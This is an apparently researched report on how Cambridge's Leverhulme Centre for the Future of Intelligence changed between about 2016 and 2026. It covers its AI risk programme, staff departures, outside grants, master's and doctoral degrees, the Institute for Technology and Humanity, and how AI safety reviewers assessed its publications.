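The Centre and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), not AI:FAR, hosted the June workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, which was planned for about 100 people. The Centre for International Law's *Dr Jon Truby participates in Cambridge University Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* confirms the hosts, and neither the Centre for International Law nor LawAI mentions AI:FAR or CSER as one. The connection with Cambridge may instead have come through the law faculty, because LawAI's founding director is also an assistant professor at the university, according to Winter in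 *Law-Following AI*.

Matthijs Maas, who had written several of AI:FAR's papers on regulation, helped to write the 2025 proceedings. But the Centre's role was probably modest. LawAI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI* named it as a joint host in 2025, while O'Keefe and colleagues credited it only with support, alongside the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which paid part of the cost.

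### What became of the spokes

AI:FAR brought together researchers in two Cambridge centres, but none of its work obviously continued the early research on value alignment in Oxford and Berkeley. Imperial's contribution had been Murray Shanahan's work on the kinds of intelligence project.

The Centre no longer includes Oxford in descriptions of its network. In September 2017 it still described Oxford as one of four partners, as did Armstrong's 2017 interview with Stephen Cave in *AI: what's the worst that could happen?* By July 2024 the Centre named only Imperial and Berkeley, as its *About the project* still does.

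The Centre could have removed Oxford at any point in the nearly seven years between the two descriptions. The most obvious reason is that Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, three months before the later one. But the end of the first projects in about 2020 would also have been a natural time, because value alignment was Oxford's main contribution. The closure did not by itself rule out a partnership, since the Centre had named its partner as the Oxford Martin School, a larger institution that outlived FHI.

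Dated copies of the Centre's website from 2020 to early 2024 could narrow this down, and records of the Trust's money reaching Oxford would be better still. Other organisations' pages are less reliable. In August 2026, for example, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) still had an old description of the Leverhulme Centre online that included Oxford.

Imperial and Berkeley remain on the Centre's list, although this doesn't show how much research they still do with Cambridge.

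### Which researchers left

Whittlestone's departure is the clearest. She had been one of the programme's most frequent authors, and the Centre dates her senior research fellowship to 2018–2021. In 2021 she also contributed to a report on extreme risks for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. AI:FAR kept listing her papers until 2023, so its publications include work by people who no longer had posts there.

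Maas was an associate fellow by September 2025. Maas's main job was probably elsewhere, since the Centre gives the same title to Ryan Burnell, who published with Google DeepMind in 2026.

In about 2023 the Foresight Institute introduced Belfield as a researcher at CSER, but by September 2025 CFI's page listed him as a research fellow. He had apparently stayed within the partnership, though someone who looked only at CSER's staff would have recorded a departure.

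In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses both centres, did not list Belfield or Burden among its academic staff. They may have left, or the list may be incomplete, since it also omitted Hernández-Orallo, who was still leading projects connected with the Centre that July. It did include Avin, as an assistant research professor at CSER. The staff pages do not give former researchers' next employers, so they cannot show whether AI companies or think tanks were drawing people away.

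### Smaller, or gathered in one place

The Centre's separate risk projects may have ended because the work shrank as people left and other subjects grew, or because the two centres concentrated it in AI:FAR. If the work shrank, the total number of people working on long-term risk at CFI and CSER should have fallen after 2020, whereas if it was concentrated, that number should have held steady.

No published staff list gives the combined number for each year, so the table counts AI:FAR's academic papers as a rough substitute. It counts repeated entries once and leaves out reports, policy submissions and blog posts.

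| Year | Papers on AI:FAR's list |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 9 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2021 | 14 |
| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 19 |
| 2024 | 12 |

The list had more papers for 2023 than for any other year, two years after Whittlestone left, which suggests that the research had become more concentrated by then rather than shrunk. But not all of the papers are about long-term risk. Some from 2023 are about conservation and the reliability of scientific research, and three from 2024 are about political bias, search results and journalism. A paper with dozens of authors also counts as much as one that two members of staff wrote alone.

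The evidence since 2024 is harder to interpret. In January 2026 the list of papers had none from 2025, but Ó hÉigeartaigh was still publishing on the supposed AI race, so probably nobody had updated the list. Belfield and Burden's absence from the Institute's staff list is a stronger sign that the research had shrunk, if they had left.

Counting each centre's publications separately would not settle the question, because CSER presents papers from AI:FAR as its own research and CFI presents the programme as one of its own. A better test would use payroll records to count the full-time posts on long-term risk at the two centres each year and identify who paid for them.

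Concentration may have made the work more fragile, even if the number of posts held steady at first. With a core of perhaps five people, AI:FAR could lose two and have far less capacity for risk research while the Centre's website still listed the same programme and three aims.

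## Outside grants, degrees and a new institute, 2018–2026

AI:FAR's budget is not public, but several funders of the Centre's other research are publicly known. The table lists grants from 2018 onwards. It leaves out fellowships for individuals, contributions to single events and the smaller sums that the Royal Society, PwC and others gave for research on narratives.

| Funder | Amount | Dates | What it paid for |
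|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $229,960 | December 2018 to July 2021 | AI narratives around the world |
| DeepMind | £175,000 | By 2021 | AI narratives |
| Christina Gaw, a private donor | Not stated | September 2020 to September 2022 | Gender and technology |
| DARPA | Not stated | 2021 to 2023 | Measuring what AI systems can do |
| Stiftung Mercator | Nearly €2 million | Five years from about 2022 | Discrimination, justice and human dignity |
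| Microsoft | Not stated | By 2025 | General scales for evaluating AI |
| Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Still running in July 2026 | A benchmark for AI agents that do data science |

Every grant whose amount is known funded ethics or the study of culture. Outside money for narratives totalled about £500,000, and the Mercator grant was worth up to £1.7 million at the exchange rate of early 2022. But the amounts are missing for all three grants for evaluating AI, and a contract with an American defence agency could have been large. The table is therefore better evidence of which subjects attracted outside money than of how much each received. It is also incomplete, because universities do not publicise every grant.

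Most of these funders supported subjects the Centre had already chosen. The core grant paid for the first narratives workshops in 2017, more than a year before Templeton's money arrived, and research on kinds of intelligence began five years before DARPA's project. Outside funders seem to have had more influence over which subjects grew than over which ones the Centre took up.

### How one grant led to another

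The best example is the research on gender and race. Christina Gaw's gift paid for two postdocs, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project*. Jude Browne and Stephen Cave led the two-year project, which aimed to connect theoretical research on gender with the work of people who build AI.

Seven months before that money ran out, the University of Bonn (2022) announced a €3.8 million grant from Stiftung Mercator for the Desirable Digitalisation project, which Cave was to lead with the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel. The University of Cambridge put the Centre's part at nearly €2 million and named both postdocs among the researchers. Drage would study AI in recruitment and McInerney anti-Asian racism. By 2026 Drage was an assistant research professor and co-directed a programme.

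Private money helped bring in two researchers, and a larger grant let them stay and build up a body of work. Jess Whittlestone left the long-term risk programme in 2021, but there is no public evidence that the Centre lacked the money to keep her, and she may have preferred another job.

The Mercator grant was large for the Centre. The University of Bonn said the money was to last five years, which works out at roughly £330,000 a year for the Centre. An equal split of the core grant would have given each of the four universities £250,000 a year, though Cambridge probably received more because it ran the Centre. Even so, the new grant may have mattered more to the research on justice than the core grant did.

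The Centre was also to work with companies on design principles that would prevent discrimination, and to produce toolkits and training for developers. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which would require assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights. Cave said that "no one currently knows" what the new systems would do to democratic rights or the rights of minorities. A funder could see who would use the results and when, which is harder with research on machines that do not exist yet.

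### The master's degrees and the doctorate

The Centre's first degree was the Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society, a two-year part-time course for people with jobs. The Centre ran it with the Institute of Continuing Education, which teaches adults. Synced's *University of Cambridge Launches the UK’s First Master’s Degree in AI Ethics* (2020) reported the launch in December 2020. The first students were due to start in October 2021, according to the Institute's *First Master’s Degree Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Launched by Cambridge*.

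Cave presented the degree as a response to current problems. He said many risks from AI were "much more immediate than a robot revolt" and gave bias and injustice as examples. Students would learn, for instance, how to tell whether an AI product is trustworthy and how to keep data private.

The syllabus is broader than the launch suggested. *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, from University of Cambridge Professional and Continuing Education, describes a first module that includes comparisons of human, animal and artificial intelligence. The second covers privacy, fairness and safety, and how near-term and long-term challenges relate. Students then study regulation and activism, and in the second year they learn methods from fields such as philosophy, literary studies and forecasting. A 15,000-word dissertation on a topic agreed with a supervisor counts for half the final mark.

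The course has about 65 places per intake and gets an average of four applications for each. In 2023 Dorian Peters, then an associate director of the Centre, said its students included senior people from most of the major technology companies, as well as lawyers, artists, journalists and staff of city councils and the National Health Service.

A full-time MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms followed. It takes nine months and trains people for research, policy or industry. Maya Ganesh, who taught on the MSt, told a mailing list for internet researchers about the "new MPhil" in December 2022 and gave a January funding deadline (Ganesh, 2022). The first class probably began in autumn 2023, since the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* quotes students from 2023–24 and none from earlier years.

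By 2026 long-term risk had a clear place in the MPhil. Its topics included AI alignment and existential risk, as well as feminist and decolonial approaches, the measurement of AI, and whether machines could be conscious. One sample question was whether AI could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Students could build their own stream from the electives, and the first example the Centre gave was AI safety and governance. Jai Patel, from the class of 2023–24, went on to work at the AI Safety Institute.

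The course's emphasis may have moved towards safety over time. In an earlier description, the University of Cambridge promised students a critical perspective on "the ethical challenges that arise from applications of AI". In its entry for students starting in 2027, the university includes safety, evaluation, possible longer-term consequences and the assessment of large-scale risks.

The earlier description also stated that the Centre had no PhD programme. Peters said in November 2023 that the Centre was keen to set one up, and the entry for 2027 refers MPhil students to the Centre's own PhD in AI and Society. The Centre could now train researchers from master's to doctorate, as a university department does.

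### How fees differ from grants

Fees come in with each new class, so they support lasting posts better than grants do, as long as enough students apply. They also leave researchers freer to choose their subjects. A postdoc on the Mercator project must work within its aims, whereas a lecturer who teaches AI ethics can spend her research time on superintelligence.

Income from MSt fees could be substantial. If each student paid £10,000 for the whole course, a figure invented for this example, a full intake of 65 would bring in £650,000. The Centre would receive much less, because the university, the colleges and the continuing education department also have costs to cover. Teaching also takes time, since every student needs a dissertation supervisor.

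Some of the Centre's posts combine teaching and research. In 2022 Ganesh was both an assistant teaching professor and a senior research fellow. Other posts are mainly for teaching. William Chan, for example, is a teaching fellow on both master's degrees and also works as a data ethics consultant, according to the Institute of Continuing Education.

On 24 October 2025, a date that appears on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cambridge announced six assistant professors across CFI and the two centres it had joined in 2023. All six would teach that year, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity:

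- at CFI, Dorian Peters in ethical design and Lucius Caviola in the social science of AI;
- at CSER, Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci in global risk and resilience, with Hammer working on infectious disease and Marcoci on AI;
- at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, Umang Bhatt in trustworthy AI and Ariel Goldstein in cognitive science and AI.

Not all of them were new to Cambridge. Peters had been at CFI since at least 2023, when she also spent two days a week at Imperial. She moved from a role in a grant-funded centre to a faculty post, although the announcement does not give the length or funding of any of the six posts. If the posts are permanent, they will affect the Centre's research for longer than most of its grants have.

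### Three centres under one banner

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023. *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the university's announcement, says the institute brought CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI together "under one banner". The Centre for Human-Inspired AI builds AI systems, such as software that helps people with severe disabilities type with their eyes, while CFI and CSER mostly study the consequences of technology.

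The Institute for Technology and Humanity was a looser arrangement than a merger. It described itself as a "home" and a "useful umbrella structure" for centres that would continue their own work, and each centre kept its name and leadership. They also have their own degrees, including an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, whose name matches the title of CSER's two new posts. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in a national register of research facilities, gives the full list.

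The Institute belongs to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, although its work includes robotics and the study of volcanoes. This was less of a change for CFI, whose first director was a philosopher. Its MPhil began in the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Cambridge's *2 courses also advertised in the Leverhulme Centre*. A later version, *1 course(s) also advertised in the Leverhulme Centre*, gives the Institute as the MPhil's home. CFI could now offer degrees through a body of its own instead of depending on a faculty with a different main purpose. FHI never had such a body at Oxford, where it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy until the university closed it.

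Cave became the Institute's first director, and he spoke more about catastrophe than he had in his papers of 2020. In BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, he said that technology could lead to "the collapse of democracy and all-out war". He also told the university that researchers should think about the worst outcomes of generative AI in advance, and that regulators needed to know how AI might work in five or ten years. This was partly because he now represented CSER as well. But the Institute did plan to research the misuse of generative AI, along with the lessons of Covid-19 and AI that responds to emotion.

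### From Price to Adams

Huw Price and Stephen Cave led the Centre together at first. Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, joined as Executive Director after the December 2015 announcement to manage the new centre, according to the University of Cambridge. An early version of the Centre's home page lists Price as Academic Director. Cave was still Executive Director when the MSt launched, but by February 2022 the university was calling him Director.

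According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, Anna Korhonen, who directed the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, joined Cave as the Institute's co-director after it opened. Rachel Adams then took over as CFI's Executive Director and became a Research Professor, while Cave remained Academic Director. The Institute's notice of her appointment is undated but was online by March 2026. It also describes her as the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation, so she may hold both jobs.

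Cave and Korhonen's workload is a more ordinary explanation for Adams's appointment than a change of direction. Each had a centre to run as well as an institute, and by 2026 both centres had an executive director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists Ramit Debnath as executive director of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The contrast between Adams and Price does suggest a change of direction, since Price had co-founded a centre for existential risk and Adams is known for research on AI and empire.

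The Centre's earlier history is another reason for caution. It began its research on stories under Price, although his background might have led people to expect something else. The research on gender, race and colonial history was already several years old when Adams arrived, so her appointment is better evidence of what the Centre had become than of why it changed. She could still influence what it does next, especially if she has to raise new funding.

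### The review and the end of the core grant

The Trust's five-year review would have fallen in about 2021. Cambridge's announcements of the Mercator grant in 2022 and the Institute in 2023 do not mention it, but neither announcement was about the Trust, and a university has little reason to publicise a funder's criticism. By 2021 the reviewers would have seen several years of work on narratives and the start of the research on gender. If they had objected strongly, the Centre might well have cut back in these areas, but it accepted nearly €2 million to expand them.

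It is also unclear when the core grant ends. Ten years from the Centre's opening would be October 2026. As of early that month, neither the Trust nor the Centre appears to have said publicly whether the grant was ending, had been extended or would be replaced by money from another funder. The money could last somewhat longer, because the first researchers were not due to start until about April 2017 and funders often let grant holders spend what is left. The Trust's rules make a second grant of the same kind unlikely.

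Cambridge's plans suggest that it expects the Centre to survive. It is taking applications for an MSt class whose last residential week is in September 2028 and an MPhil class that starts in October 2027. It also appointed an Executive Director within about a year of the grant's likely end. In the summer of 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced a new project called AI for Social Good, though it is not clear which of the three centres will run it or who is paying for it.

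The Centre still needs money, and the University of Cambridge's fundraising page invites individual donors and companies to give support that will "ensure that the Centre has the resources needed" for its research. Universities also raise funds for healthy centres, so this is no sign of a crisis. But the Mercator grant should end in about 2027, and the Centre will then have lost its two largest known sources of research money within about a year. Fees can pay for teaching staff but are unlikely to cover many postdocs.

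### Whether the money favoured ethics and the humanities

Limited funding could have moved the Centre towards ethics and the humanities if outside funders, students or the School of Arts and Humanities preferred those subjects.

The main evidence that funders' preferences explain the Centre's move towards ethics and the humanities is the Mercator grant. It was by far the largest outside grant with a known amount, and it paid for work on discrimination, dignity and justice. The sequence of funding from Gaw's gift to the Mercator grant also supports this explanation, because it kept researchers in those subjects at the Centre. But DARPA, Microsoft and Open Philanthropy paid for the evaluation of AI, which is neither ethics nor a humanities subject. A proper test would also require a record of failed applications. Funders' preferences mattered a great deal if the Centre applied for, say, ten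 grants on long-term risk and won none, but its own preferences mattered more if it never applied.

Donors also funded work on long-term risk. The Trust had given the core grant for research on AI's long-term impacts, and Elon Musk had paid for a grants programme. Open Philanthropy's 2018 recommendation for FHI could have been worth nearly £4.5 million a year, more than four times the Centre's average annual core grant. So a shortage of money for long-term risk cannot explain why the Centre's other work grew faster.

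However, money for a subject does not reach every centre that studies it. A donor concerned mainly with human extinction could give to FHI or CSER, which were devoted entirely to existential risk. CFI had a broader remit and could offer more to a foundation interested in justice or a company that wanted to test its models. If donors reasoned this way, CFI would have struggled to raise money for long-term risk even while the field was well funded. CSER's accounts could help to test this by showing whether it received gifts for research on AI risk while CFI raised money for other subjects.

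Demand for teaching is a weaker explanation, mostly because it came too late. The first students started in October 2021, four years after the Centre began studying narratives and after it had published its best-known paper on race. Student fees may since have helped keep ethics researchers employed, and the MSt was certainly about present harms when it launched. But the MPhil of 2026 gives safety at least as much prominence as justice. Students who want to work for a government safety institute or an AI company also create demand, and they probably became more numerous after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

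The School of Arts and Humanities has some obvious influence. Its head of development is the contact for gifts to the Centre, and presumably knows donors interested in the arts and humanities. The Institute joined the school only in 2023, too late to explain the earlier growth, although the Centre's connections with philosophy and with CRASSH were older. The school also took in CSER and a centre that builds AI. The six posts of 2025 were a good opportunity to turn the Institute towards the traditional humanities, if the school had wanted to, but none was in literature, history or philosophy.

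## What changed in programmes, people and publications

The Centre changed its list of programmes very little after 2019. It had five in July 2019, and it still had five in September 2025, only one of which was new. The 2019 list already included AI: Futures and Responsibility, so that programme seems to be older than the dated material on its own website suggests. The aims in the table are shortened from the Centre's own descriptions.

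| July 2019 | September 2025 | Aim in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Intelligence | Same | Study intelligence in machines, people and other animals together |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility | Same | Learn how the long-term development of AI can be demonstrably safe and as beneficial as possible |
| AI: Narratives and Justice | Same | Understand the cultures that influence how people see and build AI, and what this means for diversity and justice |
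| AI: Trust and Society | Same | Examine the effects of AI on society today and ways to preserve fairness, accountability and democracy |
| Philosophy and Ethics of AI | AI: Innovation & Praxis | Develop tools, methods and good practices for beneficial AI, and explore AI in creative work |

One programme in five dealt directly with long-term risk at both dates, close to the 2016 share of two projects in nine. By this measure the Centre's focus did not shift, but the measure is crude because a programme with two researchers counts as much as one with twenty.

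The one change replaced theory with practice, since "praxis" means putting ideas to use. It fits the toolkits and training for developers that the Centre promised under the Mercator grant. We can't infer anything from it about long-term risk, because philosophers can study either present or future systems. Philosophy also continued at the Centre after the programme ended. The Centre still teaches an MPhil in ethics, and its subjects in 2026 included consciousness.

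### The wording of the mission

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence changed how it described its purpose more than it changed its programmes. In September 2017 it called AI a "potentially epoch-making technology" and said its goal was to make the best of AI's opportunities "as it develops over coming decades". A shorter mission statement on its jobs page in July 2024 left out both phrases, though perhaps only for brevity.

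Neither phrase is in the University of Cambridge's fundraising text of 2026 either. The aim there is to make AI "a force for good", which applies as well to hiring software as to superintelligence. The text also gives eleven examples of what the Centre studies, and a comparison with the nine projects of October 2016 shows which subjects are new:

- Four continue earlier projects: algorithmic transparency, the nature of intelligence, automated warfare and democracy.
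- One, consciousness, is close to the old project on whether AI could be an agent or a person.
- Six had no project of their own in 2016: social AI, feminist AI, AI-amplified injustice, geopolitics, the natural environment, and "global and pluriversal design", which tries to make room for many ways of life instead of one.

The 2026 examples omit value alignment and horizon scanning, the early projects closest to long-term risk. This omission is a clearer sign of a shift than anything else the Centre or the university has published about the Centre's aims.

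The fundraising text is better evidence of what the university expected donors to like than of how the researchers spent their time. The university may have chosen examples to suit donors interested in the arts and humanities, and "geopolitics" could also cover the supposed AI race with China. Research on alignment had not stopped. AI:FAR's list for 2024 includes a paper on the alignment and safety of large language models, co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and another on international scientific assessments of AI's risks.

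### Who worked there

The Centre's public staff lists do not sort people by field, so a comparison has to start from what is known about individuals. Zoubin Ghahramani, one of the two founding leaders in Cambridge, was an AI researcher. Neither of the leaders in 2026, Rachel Adams and Stephen Cave, is a computer scientist. The other AI researchers among the founders were at the spokes, so a list of Cambridge staff would not have included them.

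The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page listed 27 people in May 2026, each labelled with one of the three centres. Of the first 15 in alphabetical order, eight belonged to CFI, five to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and two to CSER. At least five of the eight at CFI worked mainly on ethics, culture or justice: Adams, Cave, Eleanor Drage, Tomasz Hollanek and Claire Benn, who directs the MPhil in ethics. Lucius Caviola is harder to place because his field, the social science of AI, could concern either present or future systems. None of the eight had a job title that mentioned risk or safety.

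This is consistent with a move towards ethics and the humanities, but the sample is small and includes only the first 15 names in alphabetical order, which leaves out Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs AI:FAR. Shared work is also missing from the labels, since Shahar Avin counts only towards CSER despite his many papers for AI:FAR.

CFI dates the risk researcher Jess Whittlestone's post there to 2021, but a review of AI safety research published in December 2020 named her among CSER's new staff for that year, so whether she counts as CFI or CSER staff in late 2020 depends on the source. The same review listed John Burden and Matthijs Maas as new at CSER. All three did research for AI:FAR, which suggests that some of the programme's growth around 2020 came from researchers listed as CSER staff.

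The full staff list of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which had 53 names in May 2026, is a better guide to departures than the academic list because it also includes research fellows and associates. Haydn Belfield and Burden are on neither list, which makes it more likely that they had left. Kanta Dihal, who directed the international research on AI narratives, is also missing from both. If all three had left, the Centre had lost a leading researcher on culture as well as people who worked on risk, and counting only departures from AI:FAR would be misleading.

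Other organisations' lists are less useful. In August 2026 the Centre for Science and Policy's website still listed 13 CFI members, with Dihal as a senior research fellow. It also listed Audrey Borowski and Giulio Corsi, who were not on the Institute's full list either. Combining the two sources without checking dates would overstate the centre's size at any one time.

The Centre's own staff page for November 2025 has more than 100 entries, but that number overstates the size of its staff. About 40 entries are for associate fellows, who mostly work elsewhere, and more than 20 are for student fellows. Some people also appear several times, such as the associate director for research partnerships, who is listed under leadership, teaching and research. The page does show how much teaching had grown, since it lists five teaching fellows and the Centre had no degree of its own before 2021.

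In July 2024, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told job applicants that former staff had moved to posts at the universities of Toronto, Glasgow and Oxford and the London School of Economics. The Centre chose which moves to advertise, so the list is little evidence of how many people joined AI companies or think tanks.

### Counting publications

A count of papers by year and subject would be the best test of whether the research moved, but no such count appears to exist. The obvious source for one, the *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI)* collection in the University of Cambridge's online repository, had no items in April 2024. AI:FAR's list of papers is not an adequate source, because it covers one programme and mixes the work of two centres.

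Someone could still do the count by collecting all the papers from, say, 2017, 2021 and 2025 that list the Centre as an affiliation. Two readers could then judge separately whether each paper is mainly about systems much more capable than those of its time. They would also need a rule for counting papers shared with other organisations.

### How readers concerned with AI risk judged the work

Some outside readers interested only in AI risk looked at the Centre's papers from year to year. The most detailed assessments come from a series of annual reviews of AI safety research published from 2016 to 2021. The reviewer wrote for people deciding where to donate, and compared each organisation's papers with its budget.

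The review for 2017 had no section on the Centre, which had been open for a year, but it discussed a decision theory paper by Yang Liu and Price. The paper argued that while people are still deciding what to do, they have no definite level of confidence about which option they will choose. The reviewer was not convinced and could not see a direct link to AI safety. Price was the Centre's director at the time, but the review treated the paper as CSER's work.

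By 2020 the Centre had its own section in the review. The reviewer described it as working "mainly on near-term issues but also some long-term", and picked out eight papers led by its researchers as the most relevant to AI safety. Every paper in the review had a subject label, and one of the labels was for near-term AI. Adding up the labels gives these counts.

| Papers in the 2020 review | Near-term AI | Other labels | Total |
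|---|---|---|---|
| Led by CFI | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Led by CSER, FHI or OpenAI, with a CFI co-author | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All papers led by CSER | 1 | 9 | 10 |

CSER led four of the papers in the second row, so they also appear in the third. Judged by the first row alone, the Centre was mostly a near-term organisation, but with the shared papers included, 6 of 14 had the near-term label. Much of the Centre's work on risk was therefore in papers that a reader would credit to somebody else.

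The labels are rough. The three other papers led by CFI included one on the Animal-AI competition and one on how openly AI researchers should publish, which the reviewer said was mostly about near-term issues. One of the papers labelled near-term, by John Zerilli and colleagues, could have been labelled long-term. It is about people who supervise an AI system and stop checking its decisions because it is nearly always right, a problem that is likely to get worse as systems improve.

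The eight papers are also not a fair sample of the Centre's 2020 publications, because the reviewer chose them for their relevance to AI safety. A fair sample would probably have included more on ethics and culture.

The reviewer was openly unsympathetic to some of that work, describing concern about the effect of biased algorithms on long-term inequality as political and, in the reviewer's opinion, mistaken. The reviewer gave "The Whiteness of AI" two sentences, objecting that black robots would be about as easy to criticise as white ones because "robot" comes from a Slavic term for forced labour. Cave and Dihal later took up a similar dilemma about race and servitude themselves, but the reviewer used it to dismiss their argument. The reviewer's judgements are fairly reliable on whether a paper helps with AI risk, but not on the quality of research about race.

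The Centre's attempts to join the two sides did not persuade the reviewer either. The reviewer argued that categories exist to summarise, and that "near-term" and "long-term" do this well enough without Prunkl and Whittlestone's four scales. The reviewer also used their own example against them, arguing that Oren Etzioni would have understood Nick Bostrom better if he had assumed that a "long-term" thinker was not predicting superhuman AI soon.

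That is a good point about Etzioni, but it does not help with research on current systems whose effects could last for decades. The reviewer suggested reading Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's before it, as a "speech act" meant to bring two groups together by declaring that they belonged together. On that reading, the paper's success would depend on whether the groups then cooperated.

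The review for 2021 covered more than 20 organisations but apparently had no section on CFI. It did cover CSER, and the reviewer agreed with another evaluator that many of CSER's researchers were not really focused on the long-term future. By that standard, even a centre for existential risk had moved away from long-term work, so the reviewer's description of CFI as mainly near-term partly reflects a narrow definition of relevant work.

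A database from the same period gives a more favourable impression. In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They counted CFI among 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on the subject. They applied a strict test, leaving out any paper that would probably have been written without a concern for such systems. They separated technical research from what they called "meta" safety, which includes forecasting, governance and policy.

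The 2020 annual review used this database to rank CFI third for citations to meta safety research published between 2016 and 2020. The review also ranked CSER third, behind FHI and Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so either the two Cambridge centres were tied or one of the rankings is wrong. Even fourth place would be high for a centre interested mainly in other subjects.

How Riedel and Deibel assigned credit may explain some of this. They divided each paper's citations equally among the organisations behind it, however many authors each had. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had seven authors from FHI and one from CFI. The database probably includes that report, in which case both organisations received the same credit for it. A few widely cited collaborations like this could have given CFI a high rank even if its own staff did little research on risk.

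The database also can't show whether the Centre's emphasis changed. Riedel and Deibel found that the 17 organisations' technical safety papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. They could not tell whether researchers had published less or the database was missing recent work, so they chose not to compare each organisation's output from year to year. The Centre's ranking is a single figure for five years, during which its first projects ended and its research on gender and race began.
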